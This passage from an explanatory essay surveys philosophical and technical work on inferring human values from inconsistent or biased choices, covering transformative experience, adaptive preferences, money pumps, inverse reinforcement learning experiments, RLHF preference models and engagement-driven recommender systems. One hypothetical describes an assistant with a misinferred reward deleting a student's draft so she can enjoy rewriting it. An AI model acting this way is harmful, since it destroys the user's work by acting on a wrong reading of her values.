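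L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices that change the person who makes them, such as whether to have a child. A woman without children can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. This casts doubt on her present preferences, which she formed without that experience. Her future self isn't a neutral judge either, since she may be equally glad of whichever choice she made. Critics reply that she could consult the reports of people who have already chosen. Paul thinks that relying on these reports alone would mean ignoring the woman's own view of how she wants to live, and suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

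Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when they shrink in this way to fit the available options. Such preferences give us reason to doubt what people currently want, even when they are content. A girl in a place where no woman goes to university may sincerely say, all her life, that she has never wanted to go. Her preferences would pass every test of consistency described so far.

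Elster distinguished adaptation from learning partly by whether the change in preference reverses. Suppose a man moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If he would prefer the village again after moving back, his preferences are following his circumstances. If he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something from living in both. Most people never return to their earlier circumstances, so the test is hard to apply, and failing it doesn't make a preference worthless. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people are too quick to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive.

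A learner could describe such changes if the person's age were added to the state, or if the problem were modeled as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the reward function can change. With either method, the learner would still need a way to decide which preferences to serve.

### What a fully informed self would want

A learner might ask what the person would want if she knew everything relevant, instead of trusting her younger or older self. Peter Railton defended an account of this kind in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full information and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good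 for Lonnie. David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), proposed that something is a value if people would want to desire it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

These accounts appeal to value learning researchers because they allow a person to be wrong about what is good for her without letting anyone else impose a standard. The same idea lies behind coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

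David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could have all the required information at once. To compare two careers fully, the graduate's adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. If she lived one after the other, the first would affect her experience of the second. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that one mind could take them all in. Some lives also depend on not knowing about the alternatives. Nobody can experience the life of an Amish farmer who has never known anything else while remembering a career in corporate law. Sobel also worried that an adviser so superior to the person she advises might see an ordinary life as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

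Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether a fully informed version of a person has the authority to advise her. How someone responds to information depends on her character, and taking in so much information would change her character. She might then ask why she should obey an adviser who shares her name and history but little else.

Defenders can reply that Railton's adviser decides what she would want if she were going to be the ordinary person again, with that person's tastes and limits, rather than choosing for her idealised self. Defenders can also require the adviser to have less information. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, but he doesn't need to have lived every possible life. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly argues that economists who try to correct only a person's choice of means avoid much of the trouble if they have identified her ends correctly. Rosati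 herself later suggested that the idealised conditions should count only if the actual person would accept them as a way of settling what is good for her. This restores that person's authority, but it also allows the adaptive preferences that Elster distrusted to affect the result.

The modest version works well for Lonnie's milk, but less well for choosing between careers or deciding whether to have a child, because the information missing in those cases includes what the resulting life would be like.

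### Is there a consistent agent underneath?

Economists have had a similar argument about biased choices. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Many behavioural economists treat such differences as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", wrote of the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

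Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. They accept that some mistakes are obvious. When energy companies sell the same product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. But no similar comparison shows whether $7.12 is too high a price for the mug or $3.12 is too low.

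To test the idea of an inner agent, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give. But there may be no formula for weighing health against pleasure, in which case he can follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without making an error of reasoning. If rationality required him to have a settled preference, he would have to invent one, and no one could claim to have discovered it in Joe. The argument also counts against full-information accounts, since SuperReasoner already has full information.

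Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this approach, she doesn't need to have the corrected preferences already.

Thoma is willing to grant that people ought to have consistent preferences, but denies that it follows that there is one consistent set for an economist to find. She describes someone choosing between three flats:

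| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose a person compares homes C, D and E by counting their advantages. She prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. These preferences form a cycle, so at least one has to change. But she may never have decided how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth, and then nothing about her determines which preference should change. Thoma suspects that analysts fill such gaps with their own values, such as a preference for health, while claiming to respect the person's own.

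### Welfare without an inner agent

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base judgements about welfare directly on choices, without assuming an inner agent. They count option x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where her choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked.

This can remove a cycle. The diner described earlier chooses fish over steak, steak over pasta and pasta over fish. If she chooses fish when all three are on the menu, then she never takes steak when she could have fish, or pasta when she could have steak, so fish ranks above steak and steak above pasta. She takes pasta over fish when those are the only options, but fish when steak is also on the menu, so fish and pasta stay unranked.

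The method also works when arbitrary anchors affect people's choices. Suppose that someone in the noise experiments would accept 40 cents after a low number but demand at least 60 after a high one. An assistant can safely accept 70 cents on her behalf and refuse 30, but her choices don't settle whether it should accept 50. The range of unclear offers narrows as the anchor affects her less. With no such effects, the method gives the same answers as ordinary welfare economics.

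Bernheim and Rangel still have to decide which features belong to an option and which belong only to the circumstances of the choice. They suggest asking whether a feature would remain if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it. By this test, being able to work on the morning train is a feature of the commuter's journey, because she can do so whoever books the ticket. The order of trains in her app belongs to the circumstances, because it no longer applies when an assistant books for her. The test gives a principled answer to a question her choices couldn't settle, though Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

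Bernheim and Rangel's method gives much less definite answers when choices change over time. If someone plans on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday and then eats cake, her choices conflict. Some would trust the plan because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later choice because people properly appreciate a reward only when they enjoy it. Bernheim and Rangel leave fruit and cake unranked unless someone can justify ignoring one of the choices. They also warn that if every conceivable situation counts, choices might conflict so often that they offer almost no guidance. An analyst would then have to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the person, which again requires a normative assumption.

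### Losing money through inconsistency

Many philosophers and economists defend consistency as a norm by arguing that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays a lot more.

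The dean hands her the contract for the full professorship and hints that she could have the assistant post instead for a $20 bribe. She pays, then pays another $20 to exchange the assistant post for the associate post, and $20 more to get the full professorship back. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop after the first exchange. She would foresee that accepting the associate post would lead her to buy back the full professorship, which she likes less than the assistant post. She would keep the assistant post, which she thinks was worth the $20.

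Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to confirm the full professorship immediately. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant post for free. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave her with the assistant post, so she would accept the associate post, which she prefers. Her first choice is then between the full professorship for $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss, because each step follows from her preferences. A longer version of the scheme costs her more than $1 million, if her preferences would still form a cycle when every option came with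 a little more money.

The graduate with incomplete preferences is harder to exploit. Suppose she holds the law offer with the extra $1,000. Someone offers to exchange it for the philosophy job, and later to exchange that for the original law offer. She doesn't consider either exchange a change for the worse, so she might accept both and end up $1,000 poorer. But she could refuse either exchange without acting against her preferences, whereas the academic can't refuse to pay without acting against hers. The graduate can also protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. After swapping the better law offer for the philosophy job, she would refuse the original law offer.

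Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not obey standard expected utility theory, which requires complete and transitive preferences, and cites recent work by Elliott Thornley and others. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, however, lists completeness among the axioms for which a compelling money pump exists. His arguments assume that only the options still open should affect a choice. The graduate's rule breaks this assumption, because she refuses the original law offer on the grounds that she once had a better one. Someone who had held only the philosophy job from the start could accept the same offer. This difference may look odd, but remembering what she gave up seems less of a burden than inventing a preference between two careers.

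An assistant acting for her could be even more cautious. Bernheim and Rangel prove that nobody can turn a planner into a money pump if the planner makes an exchange only when the person's choices unambiguously support it. Such a planner would never swap the better law offer for the philosophy job, so incomplete preferences are compatible with a policy that avoids guaranteed losses.

### Wanting to be consistent

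Evidence that people are inconsistent, or even that they lose money because of it, doesn't show that they would want someone to remove the inconsistency. Some people do want it removed, including the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory. Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which violated his own axioms.

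He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the first 11 mattered, and for those tickets the two choices were identical. He decided that his second answer had been a mistake and changed it, although he still felt drawn to it. As Infante and colleagues point out, he could have met the theory's requirements equally well by keeping that answer and changing his first.

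Savage had already accepted the axioms, and he made the correction himself. To make it for him, an AI system would have needed to know that he wanted to be consistent and which answer he would give up. Other people might look at the same tickets and keep both answers. Tversky's student still found the rule behind his preferences reasonable after seeing that they formed a cycle.

A general wish to be consistent does not determine which preference to change. The academic could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal would put a different job at the top. She might welcome help seeing the cycle but still object if an assistant chose the job for her.

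Someone with inconsistent preferences might also have no reason to want them corrected. Thoma describes a person who keeps changing her mind between two flats when no fact about her determines which is better for her. As long as changing costs nothing, she isn't acting against her own interests, and an adviser who steers her towards one flat and makes her stick to it may do more harm than good. If the estate agent charges a fee for each change, she has a reason to settle on one flat, but it could be either.

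## Simulations and user studies of learning from irrational people

Engineers who want a machine to learn from a person's inconsistent choices have to give it some account of how people go wrong, even if philosophers can leave open whether one reward function underlies those choices. Some engineers have written known biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, into the behavioural model, while others have let the learner infer the biases from data. Both approaches have outperformed the standard models in tests, mostly in small simulated worlds where the researchers chose the true reward function themselves.

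### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It considers many possible people, who differ in how much they like each option, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, how noisily they choose, and whether they can foresee their own changes of mind. It then works out how likely each of them would be to do what it has observed:

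P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In their example, Alice sets out for lunch and can choose between a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops, one close to her starting point and one beside the road to the café. She walks towards the café and then turns into the second doughnut shop. A standard learner can't explain this route by her preferences, because she would have kept walking if she wanted the café and gone to the nearer shop if she wanted a doughnut. It has to treat the walk as noise.

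Hyperbolic discounting explains Alice's behavior. Suppose a meal worth U points feels worth U / (1 + d) when it is d minutes away. The café is worth 11 points and a doughnut 6. At the start, the café is seven minutes away and feels worth 11/8, or about 1.4, while the nearer doughnut shop is four minutes away and feels worth 6/5, or 1.2, so Alice heads for the café. Four minutes later, the second doughnut shop is one minute away and the café three. The doughnut now feels worth 3 and the café 2.75, so she stops for the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she did not foresee this. Beth has the same tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a slightly longer route to the café that avoids the second shop.

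Evans and colleagues then gave their learner three outings by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A standard learner infers that she prefers doughnuts, since she chose them more often. Theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her detour suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 27 (54%) also thought she preferred the café, so their judgments, like the learner's estimate, were close to evenly split.

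In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk without knowing how well the walkers knew the area. Many suggested false beliefs, such as that Alice hadn't heard of the nearer doughnut shop or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop that had closed. The learner and the judges agreed on which three of the four kinds of explanation were most likely, and both rated temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if her values fall in a narrow range. With the numbers above, the café must be worth between 9.6 and 12 points. Below that range she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it she would walk past the second one.

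The experiments are good evidence that a machine can reason about temptation roughly as people do. They can't show that the reasoning is correct, because Alice is fictional and has no real preferences to check it against. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement. Until then, a learner that agrees with the human judges has adopted their normative assumption that giving in to a doughnut is weaker evidence of a person's preferences than setting out for a salad.

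### Accurate predictions and wrong values

A learner that doesn't model a person's actual bias can become confident of something false. In a 2017 post on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a student with nine days to finish a tedious paper. A fully rational student would do the work on the first day or never. After watching her put it off for six days, a learner that allowed only for random mistakes was very confident that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the last possible day, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

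More data may not correct such an error. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the days correctly. A learner that infers her goal could predict all 100, but would score lower if it made a few small mistakes about her plan. The difference matters when a shortcut appears, because the first learner will predict that she ignores it. Steinhardt and Evans add that most available data are short snapshots of many people, which seldom show a whole long-term plan. Companies with years of records on one person see mainly what that person does online.

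Even perfect prediction of behaviour would not be enough to identify a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of real and imagined situations. People reject it because of what they know about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn that knowledge into a formal assumption. They mention the possibility of predicting what a person would choose after long reflection. That replaces the question of whether Bob values smoking with the question of which conditions make his reflection trustworthy, a problem that full-information theories of value also face.

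### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

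Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself by training a neural network to take a map and a reward function and produce a particular demonstrator's behaviour. Since Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a planner cannot be learned without assumptions, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This was not enough to determine the planner, so one version of the learner was also given the demonstrator's true rewards in some of the tasks. The other was given none of the true rewards but started from a planner trained to act optimally, on the assumption that the demonstrator was not far from optimal.

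They tested these learners on 14-by-14 grids with twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisier versions of the first six. The table shows what share of the best possible reward, on average, a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of the best possible reward |
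|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner with no known rewards and no starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases helped, but only with an anchor. Without one, the learner couldn't rule out the mirror-image explanations from the impossibility proofs.

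The problem was not visible in the predictions of the learner with no anchor. When the demonstrator was optimal, this learner predicted 72% of the demonstrator's moves after the experimenters rearranged the walls, more than any other method tested. An exact planning algorithm predicted only 26% of the moves but recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum. Even a correct account of the demonstrator would miss many moves, because several are often equally good. This is a clear example of the gap between predicting behavior and inferring values that worried Steinhardt and Evans.

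Comparison with the exact algorithm also showed a drawback of flexibility. The learned planners only approximate planning, and with the optimal demonstrator they recovered rewards worth about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their own figures are a little more favorable to the learned planners, because the exact algorithm did badly with most of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 72% over all twelve. Better neural networks than those of 2019 might reduce the loss, but they would not remove the need for an anchor, which is a matter of logic.

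### When mistakes reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the learner knows the bias.

Suppose two people prefer tea to coffee, one by 1 point and the other by 3. If both are rational, both always order tea, and an observer can't tell whose preference is stronger. If both follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the first orders tea 73% of the time and the second 95%, so an observer can infer the strength of each preference from how often each person orders coffee. Systematic biases can also help an observer infer preferences. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver could merge between two cars or leave the road to overtake. A driver who planned well ahead merged regardless of how much she cared about speed, while a short-sighted driver merged if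 she cared little about speed and overtook if she cared a lot.

They measured this by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. The driving simulation had four possible reward functions, so a learner with no evidence would score ln 4, about 1.39. After watching the driver with the longest horizon, the learner scored 1.38, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it scored 0.69, the same as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two. In randomly generated worlds, every bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses could, at some strength, make inference more accurate than rational behaviour did.

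The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model. Learners that treated biased people as merely noisy often did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, when a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further off, the learner concludes that the two must be almost equally good. But the model did not have to be exact. Learners often beat the Boltzmann model even when they knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or when they used a different model of short-sightedness from the one that fitted the person.

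Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This may suit driving, but it would be poorly suited to finding out whether someone wants children, because the learner would need to know in advance which parts of the person's behaviour came from the bias.

### Small errors with small and large effects

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how quickly inference gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

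The discouraging result holds for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner sees someone set it at 1 and infers that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low ones but has a strange fixation on a tiny interval around 1. The learner's model of her is wrong only about that interval, yet its conclusion about what she likes is as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues proved that for any set of observations there is some person of this kind. They consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the learner observes.

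The encouraging result excludes these cases by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. Let θ be the unknown number in the person's reward function and θ̂ the learner's estimate. Then

expected (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one value of θ from another. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the typical error is at most 0.2. If c is 0.01 instead, the limit rises to about 1.4, which is useless when θ lies between 0 and 1. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small maze in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

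In Hong and colleagues' simulations, small errors in the learner's model of a person led to small errors in the inferred reward, whether the simulated person overestimated their control over events, was short-sighted or was still learning the task. They also recorded ten volunteers playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, whose location the learner had to infer. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the learner's model from perfect play towards a computer imitation of the volunteers, its estimates steadily improved. The imitation also generated the play that the learner observed, so the final model was exactly right by construction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that partial improvements to the model help, but gives little evidence of how closely a model can match a real person.

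These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error about someone's discount factor can make the inferred reward worthless, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine a single value of θ if the model were correct, and in their tests the reward function had only one unknown number, such as the value of a goal. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including absurd ones that reward a man for leaving a bakery, which a learner that can adjust only the value of cake could not infer.

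The two groups also measure error differently. If a man slightly prefers cake to fruit and the learner concludes that he slightly prefers fruit, Hong and colleagues count a tiny error. Skalse and Abate count the largest error possible, because his ranking is reversed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they give no guarantee about how well a machine would act on what it learned.

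Their guarantees can also be very loose in practice. Suppose there are five possible actions and rewards of up to 3 points, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97. Their formula then allows a divergence of up to 500, which rules out almost nothing. The reassurance comes mostly from the simulations, and it applies best to an engineer who knows the form of the reward function and needs to fill in a few numbers, but nobody knows that form for human values.

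### Judging a path by its score or its decisions

Learners that use people's comparisons instead of their actions need a model of what a comparison expresses. When people compare two short stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot at work, the usual model assumes that they prefer the one that collects more reward during the clip. This total is the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this its regret, and add it up over the steps of the clip:

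regret = Σ [ max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every minute it takes to get home. Two drivers start from the same corner and drive for two minutes, one towards home and the other away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first driver has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because she has wasted two minutes and needs two more to get back to the corner. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first driver.

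Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, who learned the scoring of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better play. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, which comparisons based on partial return may not do. For example, changing the penalty of 1 point a minute to a bonus of 1 point doesn't change the difference in return between two clips of equal length, but it makes staying on the road forever the best policy.

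The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people recognise good decisions when they see them. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less plausible when people have less expertise.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines another problem with confusing the two models. If people judge decisions and the learner treats their judgments as rewards, it learns how good each action is compared with the best one available. A machine can act well on those scores while the world stays the same but may fail when it changes, so the learner loses the main advantage of learning a reward instead of copying behaviour. If the railway reroutes the commuter's direct train, for example, boarding it will keep its old high score, because the score recorded that boarding was a good decision and not that she wanted to reach her office.

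### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to influence people to choose in the way a model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same kind of delivery game. In their first experiment, some participants saw each route's partial return, some saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the figures, but in both groups that saw them, choices moved significantly towards the routes the figures favoured. This method can't work outside the laboratory, because a designer who could calculate the figures would already know the reward function.

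The second method was to teach people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it in their comparisons. With ten participants in each group, both kinds of training changed how people chose. Training in regret also led to better reward functions being learned from their choices, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a spaceship game. The effect of training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no significant effect. They suspect the participants were tired because regret is harder to calculate.

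A third method changed only the wording of the question. This takes little effort but is less reliable, since it had significant effects for only some models in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. This is true almost by definition in their experiments, because they told participants what every coin and obstacle was worth. The reward function was the scoring of the game, which training could not change. Teaching participants to compare routes by regret could make their comparisons reflect that scoring more accurately.

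The effect of training annotators is less clear for questions that have no official score. Suppose annotators compare two long conversations in which a chatbot advises someone about leaving a job. Training them to judge decisions would focus them on how well the chatbot used what it knew, while training them to judge results would focus them on whether the person felt better at the end. If the annotators already had settled views about good advice, the training might only help them express those views consistently. But if they were forming their views as they answered, the training would partly determine what those views were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this point when they describe human feedback as reflecting both people's underlying preferences and the interface used to collect them.

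To help separate the two possibilities, researchers could train one group to judge by return and another by regret, in a task where participants aren't told what anything is worth. They could then learn a reward function from each group, using the model that matches its training. If training affects only how people express their values, the two reward functions should roughly agree. If they differ, the training has probably changed what people value, or at least one of the models is still wrong.

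### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, is the best-known advocate of using it to learn human values, as Steinhardt and Evans note. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he accepts that people are irrational but denies that this defeats the project. He wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, and to treat behaviour as evidence of it, interpreted with a realistic model of human thinking. For example, when the Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, the better explanation is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose.

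The tests support part of this answer. The learner that observed the lunchtime walkers stayed uncertain, and its uncertainty resembled that of human judges. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a roughly correct model of human thinking can be enough to infer what people want.

But a learner that is uncertain only about the reward can still go wrong. The one that watched the procrastinating student started out uncertain how much she cared and became confident in the wrong answer, because its model of her was fixed. Uncertainty about everything doesn't work either, as the 3% result shows. Russell's learner needs assumptions about human thinking that are firm enough to exclude mirror images, but uncertain enough to let it recognise an unfamiliar bias.

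Psychology can supply some of those assumptions, such as how much people remember and how far ahead they plan. But psychologists can't always tell which parts of a mind are limitations and which are values. The distinction is easy to draw for Lee Sedol, because everyone agrees on the goal of Go. For Bob's smoking, most people think they know the answer. For someone who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, there may be no correct answer for the learner to infer.

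### Scoring a learner without a known answer

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because the programmer of a simulation knows their true reward functions. They could have asked volunteers to behave in some way and then state their reward functions, but the statements might contain the same biases as the behaviour. If the experimenters were wrong about those biases, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences."

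Most of the studies with real people also specified the reward function, by telling participants how many points a coin was worth or where to land the spacecraft. This is a fair way to test whether a learner can infer a goal despite people's mistakes in pursuing it, but it can't test whether people have a consistent reward function for their lives as a whole.

The learners could not have reported its absence either, because each returns whichever reward function, or distribution over reward functions, best explains the behaviour. If the graduate who can't rank law and philosophy spent years trying both, such a learner might infer that she valued them equally, or that she had a strong preference and a weak will, but it could not report that she has no ranking.

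Simulations could address part of this gap. A programmer could create demonstrators whose preferences form a cycle, or whose reward function changes halfway through, and check whether the learner's predictions fail in a recognisable way. The tests of transitivity on language models used a similar method to show where the Bradley-Terry model fails, and they succeeded because that model is rigid. But the more kinds of bias a learner allows for, the more easily it can explain a person with contradictory values as a consistent one with an unusual planner.

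## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in use

For years, recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next, have inferred what people want from what they do. Most rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Nobody knows the users' true reward functions, so researchers can't score these systems as they would score a learner in a simulation. But researchers can compare what users engage with to what they say they want, or change the feeds of randomly chosen users and see whether their attitudes change.

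### When longer visits bring less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill. Their model puts in the host's position an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay.

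The user in the model has an impulsive system and a reflective one. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, she moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether she stays. Her visit depends on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
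- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

She first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So

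items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0, because she stops visiting |

The platform sees her visits grow longer until she abruptly quits. It can't detect the problem from visit length, because better content would also lengthen her visits. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.875, she would also see 8 items per visit, but her benefit would be 8 instead of 2.

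Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since the items that hook people may also be the ones they value. If v rises with moreishness as v = 2 + 0.8p, her benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero just below p = 0.9, where her visits are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit over only part of the range, and the platform can't tell from engagement alone whether it is in that part.

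Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones. This normative assumption is plausible for potato chips, but it also gives the reflective system a settled valuation of everything on the platform, much like the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues doubted. The model shows what goes wrong if people have such a system and a platform ignores it, but not whether real users have settled reflective preferences. Researchers can only investigate that by asking them.

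### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The latest tweets provide a baseline that already reflects each person's choice of whom to follow.

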